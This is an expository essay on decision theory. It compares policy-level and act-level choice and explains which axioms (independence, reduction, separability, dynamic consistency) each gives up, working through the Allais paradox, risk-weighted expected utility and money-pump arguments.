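# Evaluating policies or evaluating acts, and which axioms of rational choice each gives up

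## Lotteries, axioms, decision trees and policies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and values. An agent is anything that can weigh options and choose one, usually a person. Most choices have uncertain results, and expected utility theory is the orthodox way to handle them. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, averages the utilities for each option using the probabilities as weights, and chooses the option with the highest average.

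Many choices also come in sequence. An investor who will learn next month whether a drug trial has succeeded can decide today what to do in either case, or can wait for the news and decide then. Deciding everything today means evaluating policies, which are whole rules for acting, while waiting means evaluating acts one at a time. For an agent that maximises expected utility in an ordinary environment, both methods lead to the same behaviour. They can lead to different behaviour if the agent violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, or if the environment responds to the agent's policy. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades over which method a rational agent should use and what each one gives up, and the same question now arises for AI agents that can bind themselves in advance.

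### Lotteries and mixtures

A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.7 is a lottery, and so is $100 for certain, which has probability 1 on a single outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most authors count every fact about the agent's situation that matters to the agent as part of an outcome, so "$100" is shorthand for a whole state of affairs with $100 added.

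Two lotteries can be mixed to make a third. For example, if a fair coin lands heads, the agent receives a ticket with a 50% chance of $100, and if it lands tails, the agent receives nothing. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance of $100 and a 75% chance of nothing. Reduction is the principle that this two-stage gamble is the same lottery as a one-stage gamble with those probabilities.

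Reduction is rarely listed as an axiom because the framework already assumes it. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that once lotteries are defined as lists of probabilities, a mixture of two lists is another list, so the notation cannot distinguish one stage from two. This is convenient, but it equates lotteries that an agent may be unable or unwilling to equate. Even before any axiom is imposed, the framework cannot represent an agent that cares whether its uncertainty resolves in one step or two.

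### The four axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern based expected utility on axioms that constrain preferences between lotteries. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B. The agent is indifferent when A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold, and strictly prefers A when only A ≽ B holds.

- *Completeness.* For any lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Offered a holiday in Bangkok or one in Cardiff, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent; it never finds the two impossible to compare.
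- *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam.
- *Continuity.* If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 note accept a minute chance of death for a small gain.
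- *Independence.* A ≽ B exactly when a mixture of A with C is at least as good as the same mixture of B with C, for every C and every positive probability of the part that differs. An agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u, from outcomes to real numbers, ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

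EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, much as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities are assigned. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in the lottery between those two that the agent finds exactly as good as Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have utility 4, and the agent's choices would stay the same.

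So u summarizes the agent's preferences over gambles. The theorem does not show that the agent calculates anything, or that a gamble is worth the average of how much the agent enjoys or values each prize. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* describes this second reading as a common confusion. In the theorem, the curvature of u must represent the agent's whole attitude to risk.

Mongin notes that the 1947 appendix in which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out their axioms had no explicit independence condition, and that other writers made it explicit over the following years. Independence matters because it makes the ranking linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from $1 million to nothing lowers expected utility by the same amount whatever else the lottery contains.

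### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked this feature in 1952 and 1953. The usual modern version of his example uses dollars instead of hundreds of millions of francs, and it is easiest to follow as a draw of one ticket from a hundred.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Q1 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
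| P2 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Q2 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

The first choice is between P1, a sure $1 million, and Q1, which has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between P2, an 11% chance of $1 million, and Q2, a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose P1 and then Q2. A sure $1 million seems too good to risk for a larger prize, whereas someone who will probably win nothing anyway may as well try for the $5 million.

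No utility function fits both choices. Preferring P1 to Q1 means that

u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0),

and taking 0.89 u($1m) from each side leaves 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0). Preferring Q2 to P2, after a similar subtraction, gives the same inequality pointing the other way.

That contradiction counts against the four axioms jointly. To trace it to independence, Mongin introduces an auxiliary lottery, ℓ, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Q1 is then an 11% chance of ℓ mixed with an 89% chance of $1 million, and P1 is an 11% chance of $1 million mixed with the same 89%. P2 and Q2 keep the same 11% parts but replace the $1 million in the common 89% with nothing. Under independence, the common part cannot affect the agent's preference, so the agent must prefer P1 to Q1 exactly when it prefers $1 million to ℓ, and P2 to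 Q2 under the same condition. An agent that chooses P1 from the first pair and Q2 from the second therefore violates independence.

This argument relies on reduction to treat Q1, a lottery with three outcomes, as equivalent to a two-stage gamble containing ℓ. An agent that rejected reduction could make the Allais choices and still satisfy independence for two-stage gambles.

Others deny that the choices violate any axiom. They argue that the table misdescribes the prizes, because winning nothing after turning down a sure million is "nothing, plus regret", a different outcome from plain nothing. If the cell for ticket 1 under Q1 is rewritten that way, the two pairs no longer match, so independence no longer applies to them. But redescribing outcomes can make almost any pattern of choice consistent with the axioms, and if it is always allowed, the axioms rule out very little.

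Allais meant the example as a challenge to the theory of rational choice, and Mongin shows that it became standard to read it mainly as a finding about how people behave only from the late 1970s on. *On The Independence Axiom* returns to something like the original view and defends the choices as a sensible response to the gamble as a whole. One of its arguments is that an agent with a large safety net in the common part can afford more risk in the rest. That is a reason to let the common part matter, but it supports the opposite pattern of choices, since people who choose P1 and Q2 are cautious when the common part is $1 million and take more risk when it is nothing. The post's other argument, that Q1 gives up a certainty and Q2 does not, fits the pattern much better.

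### Risk-weighted expected utility

Several theories allow the Allais choices without redescribing the outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a convenient one because a few lines of arithmetic are enough to apply it. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts by rearranging the ordinary formula. List a lottery's outcomes from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. The agent is certain to get at least u(x₁). It may also gain the step up from x₁ to x₂, then the step from x₂ to x₃, and so on, and expected utility weights each step by the probability of doing at least that well:

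EU = u(x₁) + P(at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + P(at least xₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The risk-weighted rule passes each of those probabilities through a function r before using it as a weight:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P(at least x₂)) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(P(at least xₙ)) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a gain gets a weight of only 0.25, so the agent tends to prefer sure outcomes.

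Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up whose utility may be 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.29 and 0.01. Expected utility slightly favours the start-up, 4.01 to 4. Under r(p) = p², the start-up scores 3.10, so the agent takes the stable job.

For the Allais lotteries, let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and keep r(p) = p². Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, report the scores that follow from Buchak's model:

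- P1 scores 1.
- Q1 scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901.
- P2 scores 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121.
- Q2 scores 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

The agent chooses P1 and then Q2, which is the Allais pattern. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose Q1 (1.09 against 1) and Q2 (0.20 against 0.11), by a margin of 0.09 each time. The difference comes from ticket 1, whose $1 million the riskier option gives up in both pairs. In the first pair, this lowers the chance of winning at least $1 million from 1 to 0.99 and the weight on that gain by 0.0199. In the second pair, it lowers the chance from 0.11 to 0.10 and the weight by 0.0021. Giving up the same ticket therefore reduces the weight more than nine times as much when the agent would otherwise be certain to win.

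Buchak replaces the independence-type condition with weaker ones and keeps completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, so the rule isolates the effect of giving up independence. However, r(p) = p² makes an agent very cautious. Thoma and Weisberg calculate that an agent with this r and utility proportional to money would refuse a bet with equal chances of losing $100 and winning $299.

They also doubt that the theory explains what ordinary people do. A sure million is not a final outcome, since life with a million can still go well or badly. When they replace each prize with a bell curve around its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the rule with r(p) = p² scores Q1 at 0.900 and P1 at 0.887, so the Allais pattern disappears. The pattern returns with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a slightly higher exponent of 2.05, but they find such a narrow spread implausible. This is a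 serious problem for the theory as an account of common behaviour. The four scores still hold for an agent whose outcomes really are final, and they are enough to show how such an agent fares when it makes choices in sequence.

### Trees, policies and acts

A decision tree shows a sequence of choices and chance events, branching from a single starting point. At a choice point the agent picks the branch, at a chance point each branch has a probability, and every path ends in an outcome. A policy, or plan, is a rule that specifies what the agent does at every choice point it might reach. Only chance is then left to determine the outcome, so each policy produces a lottery over final outcomes.

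The first Allais pair can be drawn as a small decision tree. The agent draws one of a hundred tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million, with no choice to make. If the agent draws one of tickets 1 to 11, it learns this, but not which of the eleven it holds, and reaches a choice point. It can keep a sure $1 million or swap it for ℓ, which pays $5 million on ten of the eleven tickets and nothing on the other. This is the only choice point, and it has two options, so the agent has two possible policies. "Keep if I get there" produces the lottery P1, and "swap if I get there" produces Q1.

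Policy-level evaluation ranks those two lotteries before the draw. Act-level evaluation compares a sure million with ℓ at the choice point, excluding the 89 tickets that the draw has ruled out. The utilities and the function r are unchanged.

| Method and rule | Keep | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-level, risk-weighted | 1 | 0.9901 |
| Act-level, risk-weighted | 1 | 1.65 |
| Policy-level, expected utility | 1 | 1.09 |
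| Act-level, expected utility | 1 | 1.82 |

The risk-weighted agent judges "keep" the better policy but, on reaching the choice point, judges "swap" the better act. The expected utility maximiser prefers "swap" both as a policy and as an act. Its score for a policy is 0.89 × 1 plus 0.11 times its score for the act, so whichever act is better at the choice point also makes the better policy. The risk-weighted score does not split up this way, because r applies to the overall chance of winning at least $1 million, which depends on both branches of the tree. More generally, given some background assumptions, an agent that follows its best plan while judging each act only by what can still happen must satisfy independence.

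In the Allais tree, the risk-weighted agent ranks lotteries the same way before and after the draw. Only the lotteries it compares change: P1 and Q1 before the draw, a sure million and ℓ after it. Ulysses, the stock example of trouble with plans, differs because his tastes change. In the tree that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, he can have the crew tie him to the mast, or sail past the sirens unbound and then either stay with them or go home. Before setting out, he ranks "sail unbound, then go home" highest of the three policies, but he knows that the song will change what he wants.

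Another reason the expected utility rows agree is that the chance of drawing one of the first eleven tickets is 11% whatever the agent's policy. If the environment set that chance by predicting what the agent would do at the choice point, even an expected utility maximiser's best policy could differ from its best act. Updateless decision theory is one response to such cases.

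## Why re-deciding at every step leads to the independence axiom

An expected utility maximiser can judge each act afresh and still carry out its best plan, because the expected utility of a plan is an average of the expected utilities of its parts. Peter Hammond proved a converse in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). If an agent always acts as its best plan would have it act, and judges each act only by what can still happen, its preferences must satisfy the independence axiom. Few people dispute the proof, but there is disagreement about whether a rational agent must accept all the premises.

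### Why the best plan has the best continuations

Suppose a plan leads to a chance point with n branches, which have probabilities p₁ to pₙ. After branch i, the rest of the plan produces a lottery Lᵢ, which gives outcome x with probability Lᵢ(x). The plan as a whole then gives x with probability p₁L₁(x) + … + pₙLₙ(x). Multiplying this by u(x), adding up over all the outcomes and collecting the terms for each branch gives

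EU(plan) = p₁EU(L₁) + … + pₙEU(Lₙ).

Suppose that the agent's best plan continues with L₁ after the first branch, although a continuation M₁ with higher expected utility is available there. Switching to M₁ and leaving the rest of the plan alone raises the plan's expected utility by p₁ × [EU(M₁) − EU(L₁)]. If p₁ is positive, so is this amount, and the original plan was not the best one. A best plan must therefore continue in the best available way after every branch that has a positive probability. A branch with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so a best plan can include any act there, however bad. Hammond avoids this problem by excluding such branches from his trees.

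Conversely, a plan built entirely from best continuations is a best plan, so an analyst can solve a tree from its ends. Economists call this folding back. The analyst finds the best act at each last choice point, replaces that point with the act's expected utility, and moves one step towards the start. In the Allais tree, folding back gives the same 1.09 as scoring Q1 directly. Plan and act agree whatever the shape of u, even if u makes the agent extremely cautious about money.

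### The proof from two trees

*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) gives a compact version of Hammond's theorem for two-stage trees. It describes an agent by the plans the agent finds acceptable in each tree, and there can be several if the agent is indifferent. The theorem has two main conditions.

- *Dynamic consistency.* The agent has one complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, and in every tree the acceptable plans are exactly those whose lotteries rank highest. What the agent does at each point is therefore what a best plan would have it do.
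- *Separability.* The acts that are acceptable at a last choice point depend only on the lotteries available there, whatever tree surrounds it. (Economists usually call this condition "consequentialism", which means something else in ethics.)

Any three lotteries A, B and C, and any probability p between 0 and 1, define two decision trees. In the small tree, the agent chooses between A and B. In the large tree, a chance event comes first. With probability 1 − p the agent gets C and has nothing to decide, and with probability p it reaches a choice between A and B.

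1. By dynamic consistency, A is acceptable in the small tree exactly when A ≽ B.
2. By separability, A is acceptable at the choice point in the large tree exactly when it is acceptable in the small tree.
3. In the large tree, the plan "A if I get there" produces the mixture pA + (1 − p)C, and "B if I get there" produces pB + (1 − p)C. By dynamic consistency, A is acceptable there exactly when the first mixture is at least as good as the second.

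It follows that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, which is the independence axiom.

Independence alone does not imply expected utility. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, describes an agent choosing between lotteries over three outcomes. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the first outcome, and uses the chance of the second only to break ties. This agent satisfies independence, and its plans and acts agree in every tree. But no utility function represents its preferences, because no gain in the chance of the second outcome can make up for any loss in the chance of the first. Continuity rules such agents out. Gul and Lantto therefore add continuity to their conditions, and also require that the agent prefer lotteries that shift probability towards larger prizes. Expected utility then follows by the standard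 proof.

### What the proof takes for granted

Gul and Lantto assume that the agent ranks all lotteries, whereas Hammond derives the ranking from behaviour. He begins with a rule that specifies at least one acceptable act at every choice point of every finite tree, and he places two demands on it. First, the rule must allow the same acts at a point whether the agent treats that point as part of a larger tree or as the start of a new one. Second, if two trees make the same lotteries available, acceptable behaviour must lead to the same lotteries in both, however differently the trees branch. Hammond shows that an agent who follows a rule meeting both demands always chooses according to a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. He also shows that any such ranking generates behaviour that meets the demands, so they place no further restrictions on the ranking. *Prerationality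 as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) extends both results to events without given probabilities.

Because the choice of A, B, C and p was arbitrary, the proof requires the agent to have settled dispositions for every possible tree, including trees it will never meet. Hammond requires this because he thinks a complete theory should handle any decision that might conceivably arise. An agent built for a narrow range of problems could violate independence outside that range without any conflict ever appearing in its behaviour.

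The proof uses reduction at step 3, where it equates a two-stage plan with a single mixture. Hammond uses it when he multiplies probabilities along a tree's branches to work out which lotteries the tree makes available. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* follows work by Robin Cubitt and lists a form of reduction for sequences of choices as a separate premise, alongside dynamic consistency and separability.

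The agent must also be planning on the same decision tree as the theorist. *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) shows that this can matter a great deal when some probabilities are unknown. An investor is considering a company whose only drug has a one-in-three chance of performing regularly and unknown chances of performing well or badly. She prefers a bet that pays $10 million if the drug performs well or badly to one that pays the same if it performs regularly or badly, because she knows the first has a two-in-three chance of paying. She also prefers a $10 million bet that it performs regularly to the same bet that it performs well, because she knows the chance of regular performance.

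The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay if the drug performs badly. If the company announces that the drug has not performed badly, the investor faces the same choice in both cases, so by the usual argument she violates either dynamic consistency or separability. Hill replies that she may not have been planning for that announcement. Suppose she thinks the company might also announce nothing. Her preference before the news can then match what she would choose if she heard nothing, even if she would choose differently after hearing "not bad". This does not affect the two-tree proof, where the agent knows the tree and all the probabilities, but it makes it harder to accuse real people of inconsistency based on a tree that someone else drew.

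### The Allais choices in stages

The Allais tree is an example of the large tree, with p = 0.11, a sure $1 million as A, the lottery ℓ as B and $1 million as C. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² plans to keep the million. But once it has drawn one of the first eleven tickets, a possibility its plan already covered, it scores ℓ at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.653 and the million at 1, so it prefers to swap.

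In the second pair, C is nothing instead of $1 million, and the same agent's plan agrees with its later choice. It plans to swap, by 0.02 to 0.0121, and still prefers to swap at the choice point, by 1.653 to 1. When the rest of the tree pays nothing, the 11% chance of reaching the choice multiplies both options' scores by 0.11², or 0.0121, because the square of a product is the product of the squares.

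With other functions r, the conflict occurs in the second tree instead. For example, let r(0.10) = 0.018, r(0.11) = 0.02, r(10/11) = 0.45 and r(0.99) = 0.9. This agent also makes the Allais choices, with scores of 1 against 0.918 in the first pair and 0.036 against 0.02 in the second. But at the choice point it scores ℓ at 0.9 and prefers the sure million, so it carries out its plan in the first tree and abandons its plan in the second.

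Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that every agent that makes the Allais choices and re-decides in this way fails to follow its plan in one of the two trees. The agent plans to keep the million in the first tree and to swap it in the second, but its options at the choice point are identical in both, so the option it prefers there is also the same.

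Lotito also reports an older version of the argument, from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins some prize Q, and a white ball wins a choice between $1 million and ℓ. The agent announces what it would choose after a white ball, then draws, and then chooses if the ball is white. Raiffa asks whether the choice after a white ball would depend on what Q was, and whether the announcement would differ from the later choice. Most people are inclined to answer no to both. Answering no to the first question amounts to accepting separability, and answering no to the second amounts to accepting dynamic consistency. Together they rule out the Allais choices, since Q is $1 million in one pair and nothing in the other.

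### Three ways to keep the Allais choices

To keep the Allais choices, an agent has to give up dynamic consistency, separability or reduction. The table shows what giving up each one means for the risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² in the first tree.

| Condition given up | Best plan before the draw | Act at the choice point |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | Keep (1 against 0.9901) | Swap (1.653 against 1) |
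| Separability | Keep (1 against 0.9901) | Keep (1 against 0.9901) |
| Reduction | Swap (1.0079 against 1) | Swap (1.653 against 1) |

An agent that gives up dynamic consistency abandons its plan, and can lose money if someone offers it the right series of trades. An agent that gives up separability keeps comparing P1 with Q1 after the draw, even though 89 of the tickets have been ruled out. Resolute choice is the best-known theory that gives up separability.

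Giving up reduction changes the plan itself. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, studies agents that treat a two-stage lottery as a different object from the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Such an agent can still satisfy compound independence, which requires that when two-stage lotteries differ in only one branch, the agent rank them in the same order as the lotteries in that branch. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe how the agent evaluates a two-stage lottery. It replaces each second-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it finds exactly as good, and then applies its usual rule to the resulting one-stage lottery.

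In the first Allais tree, the certainty equivalent of ℓ has utility 1.653. The plan to swap becomes an 89% chance of utility 1 and an 11% chance of utility 1.653, which scores 1 + 0.11² × 0.653 = 1.0079, compared with 1 for keeping. The agent therefore plans to swap, and at the choice point, where it looks only at what can still happen, it does so.

The drawback is that the agent's valuation depends on the order in which it receives information. If a single draw settles everything, Q1 scores 0.9901 and the agent prefers the sure million. If it first learns whether its ticket is among the first eleven, the same final probabilities score 1.0079. If it first learns whether it holds ticket 1, the score is 0.9901 again. So this agent makes the Allais choices between one-stage lotteries, but not in the staged trees, where it swaps both times.

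Segal found that reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility, while either of the first two alone is compatible with any preferences between one-stage lotteries. So in Hammond's argument, folding back a tree restricts how an agent ranks one-stage lotteries only if the agent also accepts that the stages make no difference.

In a passage that Dekel and colleagues quote, von Neumann and Morgenstern say that the rule for combining chances is probably the critical axiom in their system. They thought that dropping or radically changing it might allow for an agent that likes or dislikes gambling itself, and they hoped someone would find a way to do this, though the mathematics looked difficult.

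One difficulty is that stages do not always have an obvious order. Dekel and colleagues consider two players who each choose a strategy at random. A player can think of her own random choice as coming before or after her opponent's. Both orders give the same final probabilities, so they would be equivalent under reduction. Without reduction, the order can matter. If the players satisfy compound independence and each regards her own choice as coming first, there is always an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that are each best against the other). If each regards her own choice as coming second, there may be none.

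Stages seem less arbitrary when they correspond to dates. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents that care when uncertainty resolves. In a simple rule of this kind, the agent takes expected utilities tomorrow, passes them through an increasing function h, and averages the results today:

value today = p₁h(EU(L₁)) + … + pₙh(EU(Lₙ)).

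Let h(v) = v², and consider a coin flip between utilities of 0 and 1. If the agent learns the result today, the value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it learns the result tomorrow, the value is 0.5², or 0.25, so it prefers to know early. Because h is increasing, the continuation that looks best tomorrow also makes the plan better today, so evaluating plans and evaluating acts lead to the same choices. The agent still satisfies independence for lotteries that resolve at the same time, so this rule does not allow the Allais choices between two lotteries that both resolve today. It departs from the standard theory by allowing a preference for early information. People who expect news about their health or income may want it early so that they can prepare.

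Economists who model saving and investment run into the same trade-off. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) note that standard models cannot combine consistent plans, separate attitudes to time and to risk, and indifference to when risk resolves. They also find that, in consumption and investment problems, moderate departures from their conditions for consistent planning can produce surprisingly small inconsistencies. An agent might reasonably accept a small inconsistency rather than adopt a preference about timing that it does not otherwise have.

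Experiments suggest that people do not agree on which condition to give up. Segal judged from the evidence available in 1990 that people often violate reduction but seem to satisfy compound independence. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested all three conditions on the same subjects, using a variant of the Allais choices in which scaling down the chances of winning reverses people's preferences. It found that violations of reduction depended heavily on how large the probabilities were. In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) had subjects bet on an urn with partly unknown contents before and after a signal. Most subjects who disliked unknown probabilities violated dynamic consistency or separability, and they were more likely to satisfy separability than dynamic consistency. People may find it more natural to abandon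 an earlier plan than to think about prizes they can no longer win, but that would not make abandoning the plan more rational.

### Does the argument assume what it sets out to prove?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected that separability is a version of independence for decision trees. People who violate independence believe that the value of one part of a gamble can depend on the other parts. An argument that they should ignore the other parts once chance has ruled them out therefore assumes the point in dispute. According to Machina, a risk that an agent has run has been consumed, which is different from being "gone in the sense of irrelevant". The risk-weighted agent in the Allais tree can give this reply. It valued "keep" as part of a package that guaranteed a million, and drawing a low ticket does not change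 what the package was.

The logic largely supports Machina. Steps 1 and 3 of the proof use only dynamic consistency and reduction. They show that A is acceptable in the small tree when A ≽ B, and in the large tree when the mixture containing A is at least as good as the one containing B. Independence and separability each make these two conditions equivalent, so for an agent that accepts the other premises, they amount to the same commitment. The argument can still persuade someone who has no opinion about independence but finds Raiffa's first "no" obvious, though it gives a convinced opponent of independence no new reason to accept it.

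Hammond answers that the description of an outcome should include anything in the past that matters to the agent. Once disappointment counts as part of a prize, as with regret in the Allais table, the small and large trees no longer offer the same options, so separability does not require the same choice in both. Hammond treats promises and resolutions the same way, since whether the agent kept or broke them can be part of the outcome. He accepts that his principle becomes a tautology if outcomes are defined broadly enough, and would rather argue about which outcomes are relevant than about the principle.

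This answer preserves separability but blocks the proof of the theorem. The proof requires putting the same A and B into trees with every possible C, and some of those trees make no sense once outcomes include their own history. For example, "nothing, after turning down a sure million" cannot be an outcome in a tree where nobody ever offered a million. Hammond needs a domain of outcomes that includes whatever the agent cares about and whose members can fit into any tree. No domain meets both conditions if the agent cares about the risks it has run.

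Hammond's other, more direct defence is that an agent at a choice point faces only the part of the tree that still lies ahead. An earlier recommendation to do something else gives the agent no reason to follow it unless the agent counts the recommendation itself among the things that matter. This is plausible for an agent that cannot bind itself and has no reason to respect its earlier decisions. Someone who thinks that adopting a plan gives an agent a reason to follow it will reject the premise.

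Gul and Lantto find Machina's objection compelling and look for a weaker principle that avoids it. They note that disappointment can explain a change of behaviour only if the agent has lost something. They consider trees in which the agent's favourite lottery at the start is still available at a later choice point, and every other option there was also available at the start. The agent has then lost nothing it wanted and gained no new options, so it has no reason for disappointment or elation, and they argue that the favourite should remain acceptable. From this principle and their other conditions, they derive betweenness, which is weaker than independence and allows some versions of the Allais choices.

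Machina's objection does not help an agent that keeps separability and gives up dynamic consistency. Such an agent agrees with Hammond that risks already run are irrelevant, but it makes plans that it will later abandon even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Hammond regards this as a serious defect in itself. The agent can also end up worse off if someone who knows its preferences chooses the order of the offers it gets.

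## What act-by-act choice costs an agent that violates independence

An agent that violates independence and judges each act only by what can still happen will abandon its best plan in some decision trees. A naive chooser does not foresee this, while a sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and plans around them. The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² can follow either procedure in the Allais tree, and each has different drawbacks.

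### The naive and sophisticated procedures

A naive chooser repeats three steps:

1. List the plans that are still available, work out the lottery each one now produces, and pick the best.
2. Take the first act in that plan.
3. At the next choice point, drop whatever chance has ruled out and return to step 1.

A naive chooser looks ahead and assumes that it will follow the plan it likes best today. This differs from what Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls myopic choice, in which the agent treats each decision as the only one it will ever make.

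A sophisticated chooser works from the end of the tree:

1. At each last choice point, find the act the agent will prefer when it gets there, and delete the others.
2. Move back one choice point. Score each act there by the lottery it leads to, given the deletions, and delete all but the best.
3. Repeat until the start of the tree.

When a risk-weighted agent folds back a decision tree, it has to carry back the whole lottery from each solved choice point, because the risk function r applies to its overall chance of doing well. An expected utility maximiser needs to carry back only the lottery's expected utility.

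In the Allais tree, the naive agent plans to keep the million, but it re-plans and swaps if it draws one of the first eleven tickets. The sophisticated agent starts its reasoning at the choice point, sees that it will swap, and removes "keep" from its options, which leaves only the lottery Q1. Both agents therefore swap, and they differ only in whether they expected to. Measured from before the draw, both end up with 0.9901 instead of 1.

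The difference matters when the agent has a decision to make before the draw. Suppose someone offers, for a fee of c units of utility, to remove the later choice so that the agent has to keep the million whichever ticket is drawn. Subtracting c from every outcome lowers the risk-weighted score by c. The sophisticated agent compares 1 − c with 0.9901, so it will accept a fee of up to 0.0099. The naive agent thinks it will keep the million anyway, so it compares 1 − c with 1 and refuses any fee.

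A more serious weakness of naive choice is that a trader can exploit it. Suppose the agent starts with Q1, which pays ℓ on the first eleven tickets and $1 million on the rest. Before the draw, a trader offers to exchange Q1 for P1 for a fee of 0.005, and the agent accepts. If it then draws a low ticket, the trader offers ℓ in exchange for the million for a further fee of 0.1, and it accepts again. Whichever ticket it draws, the agent ends up with what Q1 would have given it, minus the fees. *On The Independence Axiom* describes a pump of this kind. The pump fails against a sophisticated agent, which foresees the second trade and refuses the first.

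| Offers | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Swaps after a low ticket: 0.9901 | Swaps after a low ticket: 0.9901 |
| Remove the later choice for 0.005 | Refuses, then swaps: 0.9901 | Pays: 0.995 |
| Exchange Q1 for P1 at 0.005, then the million for ℓ at 0.1 | Accepts both: 0.982 | Refuses the first and keeps Q1: 0.9901 |

The scores are all from before the draw.

### A money pump that works against foresight

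A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent that knows the whole series to pay for something it could have kept for free. An agent with foresight can avoid being exploited by the trader in the last row of the table, but *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a pump for independence that relies on the agent's foresight. It applies to any agent that prefers A to B but prefers the mixture pB + (1 − p)C to the mixture pA + (1 − p)C. For the risk-weighted agent, A is ℓ, B and C are both $1 million, and p is 0.11.

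1. The agent already owns pB + (1 − p)C, which in this case is a sure million. An exploiter tells it every offer that will follow.
2. The exploiter first offers to go away for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the event with probability p occurs, the exploiter will offer A in exchange for B, at no charge.
3. The agent knows that it would accept that exchange, because it prefers A to B.
4. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to pA + (1 − p)C, which scores 0.9901.
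5. With a fee of 0.005, paying leads to a score of 0.995. The agent pays.

The agent ends up with a million minus the fee, when it could have kept the whole million by refusing every offer. This is the same transaction as paying to remove a later choice, except that the exploiter created the choice in order to charge for removing it.

The argument relies on several principles:

- *Separability*, which Hammond's argument also uses.
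- *Foresight.* The agent predicts its later choices by working backwards. It has to trust its own rationality only at points it can reach without having chosen irrationally. The pump needs no more than this, because paying ends the agent's choices.
- *A margin of preference.* An agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another would give up at least some small amount to have it.
- *Unexploitability.* It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that the agent could have kept free by walking away from all the offers.
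- *No rational luck.* If a set of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, even if the situation never arises.

The pump must also be possible, which someone might deny if outcomes include their own history.

A defender of the agent can object that it never had the option of keeping the whole million. At the first choice it cannot make its later self refuse ℓ, so paying is the best it can do. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers this objection in its treatment of cyclic preferences. It accepts that the payment looks rational given the preferences, but criticizes the preferences because they are the reason the agent cannot rely on its later self. This reply seems right as far as it goes. Unlike someone who buys a lock to keep out burglars, this agent is paying for protection against its own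 later choice, which it will make with full information and unchanged tastes.

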